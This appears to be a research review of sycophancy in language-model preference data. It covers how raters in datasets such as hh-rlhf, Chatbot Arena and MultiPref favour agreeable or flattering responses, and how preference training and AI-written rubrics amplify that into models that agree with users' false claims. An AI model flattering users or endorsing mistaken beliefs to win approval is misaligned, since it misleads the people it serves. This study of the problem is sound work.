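Meta researchers conducted the audit and also built Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest preference for agreement. Three people (Yasha Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel) worked on both. The audit's code is public, so an outside group could repeat the analysis.

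The authors repeated it with two other language models as graders, each on part of the data. Each cell below gives the gap in points, then the share of wins excluding ties.

| Dataset | Gemini 3 Flash (main results) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6; 58.8% | +7.1; 56.2% | +9.2; 58.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6; 58.9% | +10.2; 60.6% | +9.2; 59.7% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5; 52.5% | +1.5; 51.6% | +3.4; 56.0% |

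Every gap is positive, and Community Alignment's is always the smallest. The order of Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf depends on the grader. Chatbot Arena has the larger gap with Claude, and the two are level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there is no good basis for ranking them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Community Alignment's gap is also fairly close to the others when ties are excluded.

Any two of the three grader models agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which response in a pair was more agreeable or whether the two were equal. Random errors of this kind tend to shrink an average gap, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger. An error shared by all three models, such as counting politeness as agreement, could bias the results in either direction, and comparing the models' answers wouldn't reveal it.

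### Why Community Alignment has so many ties

Annotators had little influence on the 70% tie rate, because a tie means that the grader gave two responses the same score. In a dataset of simple pairs, the tie rate would be the same whichever response people chose. In Community Alignment, the annotator's choice determines which three pairs are counted, but it doesn't change how agreeable any response is. Most of the 70% must therefore come from the candidate responses, the prompts and the grader, so the rate doesn't show that annotators didn't care about agreement.

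The candidate responses are a likely cause. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, explain that one language model wrote all four responses after being told to express "diverse values". The responses differ mainly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, and much less in style. Four responses can suggest trips for different kinds of traveller and still all agree with the user's idea of a good holiday. In Chatbot Arena, two models from different companies may well differ in how readily they correct people.

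The results also depend on the prompts. Among pairs judged by Community Alignment's US annotators, 80% were tied on agreeableness when the user's factual claims were valid, but only about half were tied when at least one claim was invalid. Responses differ more in agreeableness when there is something to object to. In addition, 37% of the dataset's examples involve how users see themselves, compared with 13% in hh-rlhf and 10% in Chatbot Arena, and much of that content can't be checked.

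The choice of grader also affected the tie rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 55% of its Community Alignment pairs as ties, while the two Gemini models rated 70% and 72% of theirs as ties. Part of that difference may come from the different subsets they graded.

The 52.5% win share is more informative about the annotators, though it also depends on how else the responses differed. Movva and colleagues found that direct, practical answers raised a response's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 36 points, while an emphasis on sustainability lowered it by 34. Preferences that strong could easily hide a modest preference for agreement. We can't tell from this dataset alone whether its annotators were less swayed by agreement or the responses differed in ways that mattered more to them.

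### When the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also split the pairs by the validity and subject of the user's claims. These are some of the resulting gaps, in points:

| User's claims | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
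| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf and Community Alignment, annotators favour the more agreeable response by a larger margin when the user's claim is valid than when it is an invalid moral claim. This is the main support for the paper's conclusion that annotators don't simply like flattery. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, users who made an invalid claim in a moral or interpersonal conversation favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, the largest figure in the table.

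The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 pairs, and in a slice of 100 pairs, half of them tied, chance can move the gap by about 14 points either way. The true differences behind +3.4 and −2.3 could therefore both be zero, while +23.4 would be well outside that range even in a slice of the minimum size. The labels are also somewhat coarse. Each conversation is labeled by its least valid claim but can count under several subjects, so in a conversation labeled both invalid and moral, the invalid claim may not be the moral one.

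The yes/no flag for inappropriate agreement is a more direct measure. In hh-rlhf, only the preferred response was flagged in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response in 6.4%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a gap of 2.3 points (the percentages here are rounded) and describe the preferred responses as only slightly more likely to be flagged. The gap is 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

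These gaps are small partly because both responses received the same flag in 80% to 87% of pairs. Excluding those pairs, as with the ties above, raters preferred the response with inappropriate agreement 58% of the time in hh-rlhf, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are each based on more than 2,500 pairs, so those preferences are unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that hh-rlhf's crowdworkers favoured inappropriate agreement about as much as they favoured agreement in general.

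That result bears more directly than the overall gap on whether agreement wins too often when the user is wrong. This seems to be the case in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena but not in Community Alignment. The main reason for caution is that the grader, Gemini 3 Flash, flagged 42% of responses as inappropriate agreement on a shared set of pairs, while the other two models flagged 31% and 32%, so some of the agreement that won may have been acceptable.

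The grader also recorded the opposite mistake, where a response strongly challenges a valid claim. When only one response in a pair did this, it won 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in hh-rlhf and 39% in Community Alignment. So part of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected. A developer who tried to eliminate the agreeability gap entirely could end up rewarding needless contradiction.

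Community Alignment's average gap is near zero, but the gap varies somewhat by type of conversation. Among US annotators, it was +10.1 points for factual conversations with an invalid claim and −14.2 for conversations with contested claims about the user's self-image. These subsets contain only 375 and 267 pairs, from roughly 125 and 89 four-way choices, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, they are a reason not to treat the dataset as evidence that recruiting annotators carefully removes the problem.

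The gap also varied with how users presented a claim. The researchers call a user's openness low if the user is defensive, plainly wants validation or treats the matter as settled. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 points when openness was low and 13.4 when it was high, and hh-rlhf showed the same pattern. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim and invited criticism, the gap was −3.5 points, meaning they were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the response that told them what was wrong with their view.

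Higher stakes had opposite effects in the two datasets with sizeable gaps. The gap rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf. In Community Alignment it changed little, from 1.0 to 1.8. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf would fit the earlier suggestion that people with a real problem mind an unwelcome answer more than workers doing a job. If so, feedback from a product's own users would be least reliable where mistakes do the most harm. But the two datasets may contain different kinds of high-stakes question, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

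### Advice with no answer key

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer. *ELEPHANT*, a study of personal advice, covers some of these questions. Its first version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets. Of these, 946 came from PRISM, in which people discuss values and controversial topics with many different models, 359 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and 99 came from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model.

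GPT-4o labelled each preferred and rejected response yes or no for four behaviours. The researchers found more emotional validation and indirect language in preferred responses, but no difference in framing or in how often responses recommended only coping or reflection when the user could have changed the situation.

Preferred and rejected responses differed in the two behaviours that concern the wording of the advice, but not in the two that concern its substance. Annotators may therefore like gentle phrasing without minding whether a response challenges the user's assumptions. However, the test was not especially sensitive, because it treated preferred and rejected responses as unrelated groups even though each pair answered the same request. Ignoring the pairing usually makes small differences harder to detect. PRISM also supplied two-thirds of the requests, so the results are weak evidence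 about each of the other datasets.

The revised *ELEPHANT*, published at ICLR in 2026, again concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. It no longer scores whether advice is limited to coping, and it adds a test of whether a model sides with whichever party to a conflict is asking. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the revised paper covers four preference datasets instead of three and finds slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

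It is also debatable whether these behaviours are sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a multi-turn test of sycophancy, criticises ELEPHANT's validation measure for counting any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a reply that goes on to disagree. *FIGS* also reports that when correct replies were rewritten in six different styles, the framing measure flagged many of them. A higher validation score among preferred responses is therefore good evidence that people like warmth, but much weaker evidence that they like being misled.

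### Features that nobody named in advance

Movva and colleagues used a program to find the ways in which paired responses differ, then checked which of those differences predicted people's choices. The studies described so far all chose what to look for in advance. Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, PRISM, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference data for Tülu 3, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes.

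The researchers first converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features, here about four out of 32. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept a description only if a second model, given only that description, could predict reasonably well where the feature appeared in 300 other pairs. Finally, they used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for the lengths of the two responses.

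Across the seven datasets, 160 features had descriptions that passed this test, and an earlier version of the paper (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists them all. None is agreement with the user's views or flattery, though a few come close. In hh-rlhf, affirmation and good wishes made no difference, and substantive advice gained 6 points over brief, enthusiastic affirmation. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points. Reddit voters favoured encouragement and anecdotes over practical guidance by 10 points, but challenging the premise of the question made little difference.

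This is at most weak evidence against the 2023 finding, because the method was poorly suited to detecting agreement. The features describe the responses without the prompt, but whether a paragraph in favour of remote work agrees with the user depends on what the user said. Adding the prompt to the embeddings did not consistently improve predictions of people's choices overall, but that test could miss a modest effect of agreement. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where false claims are easiest to identify.

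The method explained hh-rlhf particularly badly. Movva and colleagues measured how much the features and a full reward model each improved on chance in predicting choices. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement in Chatbot Arena, but only 30% in hh-rlhf. They therefore don't capture most of what a reward model can learn from the hh-rlhf crowdworkers' choices, which could include a preference for agreement.

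The study is more informative about how much preferences differ between datasets. The researchers chose a dozen general features and had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of each feature, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely in hh-rlhf. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature tested.

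In one of these reversals, Reddit voters favoured responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, which Movva and colleagues call an anti-sycophantic feature, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them. This result and the Meta audit's finding that Community Alignment had the weakest preference for agreement can both be true, because a response can criticise an industry or a policy without contradicting the user. Unlike in the other datasets, most Reddit voters are not the person who asked the question, and they may enjoy blunt criticism more than the person it is aimed at.

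Responses that expressed uncertainty or avoided a direct answer lost 14 points in hh-rlhf, and cautious, noncommittal responses lost 21 in Chatbot Arena. Tactful corrections often contain hedges, so some may have lost because they sounded unsure rather than because they disagreed with the user. A simple count of agreement and disagreement can't separate these two causes. If hedging was the cause, firmer wording might help corrections win more than using annotators who are less fond of agreement.

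### From public datasets to a developer's own

A developer can't assume that a figure from a public dataset applies to its own data. In Chatbot Arena, the average gap is 8.6 points, but in the slices above it ranges from −3.5 to +23.4, depending on what users claimed and how they claimed it. A developer whose annotators had the same tastes as Chatbot Arena's voters could still have a very different gap because its prompts are different. To predict that gap, we would need to know how often the developer's users are wrong, on which subjects, and how much the candidate responses differ in agreeableness. Companies don't publish that information.

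The public datasets also leave out much of what developers now do. None of the three in the Meta audit includes judgments from professionals assessing answers in their own field, or from AI labellers applying a company's rubric. Chatbot Arena comes closest to feedback from product users, but its visitors choose between two answers, while someone who presses thumbs-up in an ordinary chat usually sees only one and can't compare it with a more candid alternative. Developers also mix datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in a mixture may cancel out or influence a model in unexpected ways.

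A small average gap also doesn't guarantee a small effect on the trained model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined labels but didn't train any models on them. Movva and colleagues trained reward models on Chatbot Arena data, but they were studying unsafe content, not sycophancy. When they reversed up to 1,000 labels in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, the reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss elsewhere. A fairly small group of labels that favor the same kind of answer can evidently have a large effect on a reward model, and votes for agreement with mistaken users might form such a group.

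The comparison makes it less likely that the 2023 finding only reflects unusual tastes among the small group of workers who supplied much of Anthropic's data. Chatbot Arena's voters were different people judging different models, and when one response was more agreeable, they chose it as often as Anthropic's workers did. We should expect some preference for agreement in ordinary human comparisons of this kind, and a developer who relies on them would need evidence to rule it out.

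The preference nearly disappears in Community Alignment, but we don't know why, because its prompts, responses and annotators all differ from those in the other two datasets. To isolate the effect of the annotators, researchers need to have different groups of people rate the same responses.

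## The same responses judged by crowdworkers, experts and AI models

If crowdworkers, specialists and an AI model all judge the same pairs of responses, differences in the prompts or responses can't explain why one group favours agreement more than another. The share of ties, t, is the same for every group. If w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the remaining pairs in which each group picks the more agreeable response, the earlier formula for the agreeability gap gives

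gap₁ − gap₂ = 2 × (1 − t) × (w₁ − w₂)

If half the pairs are tied, a group that picks the more agreeable response in 59% of the other pairs will have a gap 9 points wider than a group that picks it in 50% of them, and the difference comes entirely from the judges.

Expertise is not necessarily the cause. Groups of annotators can also differ in pay, instructions and time spent on each pair. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions may change what raters prefer, possibly in the same direction for everyone who works under them. They have no data yet to test this hypothesis, but it is a reason to compare groups that work under similar conditions.

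### Who counted as an expert in MultiPref

MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, comes fairly close to this design. It has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations and partly from Anthropic's 2022 data. Two experts and two non-experts judged each pair, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied a fifth label. The human annotators could declare a tie or rate one response as slightly or significantly better.

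*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MultiPref's creators recruited 189 people through the research platform Prolific and used their education, such as a bachelor's or graduate degree, to decide who counted as an expert. A degree doesn't show that someone knows the subject of a particular question, and most of the select hh-rlhf workers who answered Anthropic's survey had degrees too. MultiPref is therefore better evidence about more and less educated annotators than about, say, physicians checking medical advice.

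Zhang and colleagues found that individual annotators often disagreed, with a weighted kappa of only 0.27. In 39% of pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. The researchers examined a sample of these disagreements by hand and attributed 38% at least partly to length, 20% to formatting and 14% to errors in a response.

Their list of causes doesn't include flattery or agreement with the user, but some disagreements about correcting users may appear under other headings. In one example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One response says the assumption is wrong, while the other says more gently that Latinos, like anyone, can experience both privilege and oppression. The researchers class this as a disagreement between two kinds of refusal, a category that accounts for 20% of the MultiPref sample.

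### Weaker preferences among experts

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared MultiPref's annotators on 40 traits. For each pair, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the response that showed more of a trait, such as verbosity, or report that the trait didn't apply. They then counted how often each group of annotators had preferred the response Gemini picked. They summarise the result in a measure called strength:

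strength = κ × relevance, where κ = 2 × agreement − 1

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait. Agreement is how often annotators preferred that response, and κ is Cohen's kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%. Strength has the same form as the agreeability gap, (1 − t) × (2w − 1). If the trait is agreeing with the user, a strength of 0.04 corresponds to a gap of 4 points.

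The groups differed most on the five traits below. Experts and non-experts each have two values because two people from each group judged every pair.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
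| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

All the groups liked and disliked the same things. Experts had the weakest preferences and GPT-4 Turbo the strongest, but the differences are small. The figures for verbosity imply that experts chose the wordier response about 66% of the time, non-experts 69% and GPT-4 Turbo 70%. The two sets of labels from the same group never differed by more than 0.02, so most of the differences between groups are probably real.

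Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and the AI labeller may rely on simpler rules of thumb. The experts' choices may instead have just been less consistent, which would weaken all their preferences. The data also fit that explanation, since the experts' values average between 84% and 94% of the non-experts' on all five traits. If a preference for agreement shrank by the same proportion, a gap of 8.6 points, like Chatbot Arena's, would still be 7 or 8 points among experts.

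### Compliments and false agreement

Four of the 40 traits are much closer to sycophancy than length or formatting is. Findeis and colleagues report results for these four across all of MultiPref's human votes combined, but not separately for experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. The table also includes their results for 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and for PRISM. Each cell gives the share of pairs in which one response showed more of the trait, then how often people preferred that response. The second figure is calculated from the published kappas.

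| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees more with the user | 4%; 52% | 11%; 66% | 11%; 56% |
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | 2%; 32% | 5%; 65% | 5%; 46% |
| Compliments the user's question or prompt | 14%; 74% | 17%; 57% | 7%; 58% |
| Reinforces the user's beliefs more | 2%; 50% | 5%; 68% | 8%; 57% |

MultiPref's annotators usually rejected a response that agreed with a false claim, but they chose the more complimentary response about three times in four. This suggests that the same people can be fairly good at rejecting false agreement and still favor praise. Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, preferred responses that agreed with false claims.

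Attitudes to refusals, rather than to truth, may explain part of that contrast. When only one response refused a request, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the refusal about 13% of the time, compared with 59% for MultiPref's annotators. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, where going along with the user can mean helping with something dangerous. Some responses that Gemini marked as agreeing with a false claim may have won in Chatbot Arena, or lost in MultiPref, because the alternative was a refusal.

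Gemini's judgement is another weak point. Two of the paper's authors checked it by hand on 101 pairs and ten traits, but none of these four traits was among the ten. They did check factual correctness, and where both they and Gemini saw a difference, Gemini picked the same response only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random mistakes would pull the 32% figure towards 50%, so the annotators' dislike of false agreement could be stronger than it looks. But a model that misjudges facts may well make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

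Without the breakdown by annotator, large differences between the groups could go unnoticed. None of the four traits is among the five with the widest spread, so the groups' strengths on each must lie within about 0.06 of one another. This limit is almost uninformative for rare traits. Only 2% of MultiPref pairs differed in agreement with a false claim, so even if experts had always rejected the response that agreed and non-experts had always chosen it, their strengths would have differed by just 0.04. Findeis and colleagues have released Gemini's trait labels, so other researchers can calculate the missing figures without collecting new judgements.

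### Flattering rewrites

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy with pairs of responses written to differ mainly in how agreeable they were. GPT-4o answered 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" It rewrote each answer to validate the user's view and mirror the user's language, without overdoing it, and then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original answer, so that any other changes caused by rewriting would affect both responses.

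Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. These people were Prolific workers living in the United States or Britain who had passed the platform's test for AI tasks, and they had to explain their choices in writing. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also judged the pairs. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, compared with about 75% to 85% of the time for the AI models.

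With only 100 pairs, chance could move the human figure by about 10 points either way. The difference between people and AI models is too large to be due to chance, but the human result is compatible with the preferences of 56% to 59% found in other datasets.

The people also agreed with one another very little. After dropping ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave each remaining pair a score of 1 if the vote was unanimous and two-thirds if it was two to one. The average was 74%, about the same as the 75% expected from three people tossing coins. A rate of 50% could therefore mean that nobody cared about flattery, but it could also mean that some judges liked it and others disliked it, or that the two versions were often too similar for anyone to care.

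This difference between people and AI models would matter in training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons scores about 1.4 higher than its rival, nearly six times the lead of one that wins 56%. Conflicting human judgements largely cancel out over many pairs, but an AI labeller with a consistent preference shifts the scores in the same direction on every pair.

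The result is relevant to at least one large modern dataset, since Skywork's AI labellers included versions of GPT-4o and Claude. But those labellers had human-judged examples to guide them, while the judges in this experiment got only a short request to pick the better response, with no warning about flattery. The judges were also models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models working from a detailed rubric could behave differently.

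AI judges don't always side with the user either. Zhang and colleagues looked at harmful or provocative prompts on which MultiPref's annotators had disagreed. When both responses refused but only one criticised the user's request or values, an AI judge preferred the critical response 65% of the time and the other 25%. An AI labeller could therefore reward validation on questions of opinion and disapproval on questions of safety. Zhang and colleagues also found that an AI judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

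Reward models gave a different result from the AI judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on an earlier and much smaller Skywork collection, and the models preferred the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. But they disagreed with the human majority on 41% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on 500 extra examples in which a sycophantic response lost. The models' preference for sycophancy fell by a further 8 points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 23 to a rise of 7. Their disagreement with people rose slightly, to 44%. The researchers call this overcorrection. That label makes sense if the goal is to match human preferences, but a developer trying to reduce flattery might reasonably want a reward model that rates flattery lower than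 people do.

### Planted errors in 2023

Earlier work supports the idea that experts give better feedback. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, and others contained invented names, wrong facts, bad advice or poor grammar. Each type had a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. The researchers checked the answers and edited them where necessary.

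The judges were 377 workers on Mechanical Turk, 20 experts, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The experts all held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they too had general education and not necessarily knowledge of the subject. Wu and Aji turned the judgements into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one type of answer leads another by d points, its expected score against it is

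1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. The published ratings imply these expected scores for a correct answer against a long answer with several major errors:

| Judges | Long correct answer | Short correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 42% |
| Experts | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 79% |
| Claude 1.3 | 88% | 60% |

The crowdworkers barely favoured correct answers over false ones of the same length, and they preferred a longer false answer to a short correct one. The experts did much better, but they judged only 200 comparisons, so their figures are less precise. GPT-4 was even better at rejecting major errors, but it preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one.

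Even when crowdworkers judged accuracy separately, they gave short answers with major errors almost exactly the same accuracy ratings as short correct ones. This suggests that having annotators rate correctness before stating a preference, as Nvidia did, works only if they know the facts or look them up.

The two AI judges agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.51) than either did with the crowdworkers or the experts (0.09 to 0.14). Adding a second AI judge may therefore do little to correct the first. But both models are now obsolete, and today's models should catch far more of these errors.

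The experiment measured whether judges noticed errors. This is relevant to sycophancy because a judge who misses an error can't penalise an assistant for agreeing with it. But none of the questions contained a false belief for an answer to endorse, so the experiment didn't measure how judges respond when a false answer is also flattering.

### Whether expertise protects against flattery

The MultiPref results somewhat support the objection that experts may enjoy flattery as much as anyone. About half of the human votes came from experts, and people overall preferred the more complimentary response 74% of the time. Since the groups' strengths on that trait differed by no more than about 0.06, the experts must have preferred it at least about 60% of the time.

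These annotators may not have been responding to the compliments themselves. MultiPref's annotators also liked longer and friendlier responses, and complimentary responses may often be both. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that education alone makes annotators dislike praise.

Subject knowledge should still help annotators recognize some kinds of flattery. An experienced programmer can see that praise for badly broken code is undeserved, while a generalist may not. The same applies to praise for an essay, a business plan or a proof, as long as the annotator can judge its quality.

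The benefit is much less clear when a user wants moral support, because a physician or an engineer has no special knowledge that would settle a family quarrel. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement in moral and interpersonal conversations even when the user had made an invalid claim, and hiring more specialists in medicine or law might do little to reduce that preference.

People may also respond differently when the flattery is aimed at them. The hh-rlhf workers and Chatbot Arena voters wrote their own prompts, whereas the Prolific workers judging flattering rewrites read replies to somebody else's opinion and showed no overall preference for the sycophantic version. This difference may explain the result, but the studies also differed in many other ways. It is hard to test with fixed responses, because each prompt has only one author and every other judge is reading replies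 to someone else.

This makes it important for developers to know who writes the prompts. If physicians write medical questions and then rate the answers, the developer benefits from their knowledge but also asks them to judge responses that agree or disagree with their own views.

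## Training experiments with AI-written rubrics and synthetic pairs

When one response was more agreeable than the other, raters in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena chose it about 59% of the time. A model trained on this mild preference can become much more agreeable, because preference training keeps pushing it towards whatever scores slightly better. Researchers have recently trained models in several experiments to see how this happens, in some cases without any human labels.

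### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues give an exact expression for how far idealised preference training shifts a behaviour. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user, let r be the response's learned reward, and let β be the strength of optimisation. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

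The covariance and the average are taken over the responses the model would have given before preference training. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement changes by roughly β × Cov(A, r). Since A is either 0 or 1, this reduces to the earlier approximation, in which the direction of change depends on the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses.

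The reward gap comes from the labels, and only from pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one. If raters choose the agreeing response in such a pair with probability w, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of ln(w/(1 − w)), and the gap is the average of these leads. This average can favour one kind of response even when raters choose the other more often. Suppose nine out of ten corrections are ordinary and lose to the agreeing response 60% of the time, while the tenth is excellent and wins 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average lead is −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic. A dataset's win rate for agreeable responses is therefore not quite enough to predict whether training will make a model more or less sycophantic.

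Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that labels favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, as in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the response that repeats it, and a rater who wrote the prompt always shares it.

The same simple case as before, in which the reward depends on agreement and nothing else, shows what the preferences measured in public datasets could do. Training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

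new odds = old odds × (w / (1 − w))^β

Suppose a hypothetical model agrees with 30% of false claims before preference training, which is odds of 0.43. In hh-rlhf, the more agreeable response won 58.8% of untied pairs, or odds of 1.43. With β = 5, training multiplies the model's odds by 1.43 to the fifth power, about 5.9, so it then agrees with 72% of false claims. The corresponding figure for Community Alignment is 52.5%, which multiplies the model's odds by only 1.65 and gives a final rate of 41%. A difference of about 6 points in label preference therefore produces a difference of 30 points between the trained models.

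| Strength of optimisation | Agreement after training, 58.8% label preference | Agreement after training, 52.5% label preference |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 38% | 32% |
| β = 5 | 72% | 41% |
| β = 10 | 94% | 54% |

The same process can also reduce sycophancy. If raters had chosen the correction 58.8% of the time, a β of 5 would have lowered agreement from 30% to about 7%.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions about any real model. The starting rate and the values of β are invented. A larger β here means stronger optimisation, whereas papers on DPO usually use β for the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The calculation assumes that every agreeing response has the same lead over every correcting one, that the reward model learns this lead perfectly, and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also leaves out any reward for being truthful,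 which could cancel or reverse the lead. The 58.8% and 52.5% cover all claims, including the many on which the user was right. In Community Alignment, raters chose the response with inappropriate agreement only 50% of the time, and with that figure the model's rate would stay at 30%.

Shapira and colleagues tested part of the theory on real reward models. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief held by the user, and had a model write 64 responses endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to an ordinary SFT model. As the theory predicts, increasing N made the model agree with the mistaken belief more often on prompts where endorsements had the higher average score, and less often on the others. Corrections scored higher on most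 prompts, though, so whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score gap on each.

### Rubrics written for a value

The theory applies to any reward, including scores from an AI labeller with a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether training on harmless-sounding rubrics can make a model agree inappropriately. They started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and thoroughness, from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations with an AI assistant, and searched for those most likely to have this effect.

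Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight, and 57.5% of the values passed this screen. The researchers took 200 that were risky and common. For each value, they gave the same model 20 scenarios, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate response, and asked which response a judge who strongly prioritised that value would prefer. It chose the sycophantic response 80% of the time on average. The researchers then picked 20 distinct values from the highest-scoring ones, including supportiveness, courtesy and mentorship.

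Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The request for the emphasised rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but several of them come close to requiring it. The social harmony rubric favours responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the user compliance rubric penalises any response that corrects the user's claims. Others are milder. The empathy rubric, for example, mainly rewards making the user feel heard. A developer who reviewed these rubrics would probably notice the problem in some but not all of them.

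The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model wrote eight responses, and an AI labeller, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each from 1 to 5 using the rubric. GRPO converts each score r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a slight preference count as much as a strong one. If seven responses score 4 and the eighth, which agrees with the user, scores 5, the eighth's advantage is practically the same as if the others had scored 1. A rubric that gives agreement one extra point can therefore strongly influence training when the responses are otherwise equally good.

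The researchers took the prompts from hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena but did not use the human choices in those datasets. After 1,000 training steps, they gave each model about 3,300 messages designed to elicit sycophancy and graded the replies with the validity-aware grader from their audit.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
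| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

The gap in inappropriate agreement between emphasised and suppressed rubrics was 2.95 points. About two-thirds of it came from emphasised rubrics raising agreement above the neutral level, and the rest from suppressed rubrics lowering it. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. Most individual models were hard to distinguish from the neutral one, but all 20 emphasised models agreed inappropriately more often than their suppressed counterparts, which would be very unlikely if the rubrics made no difference.

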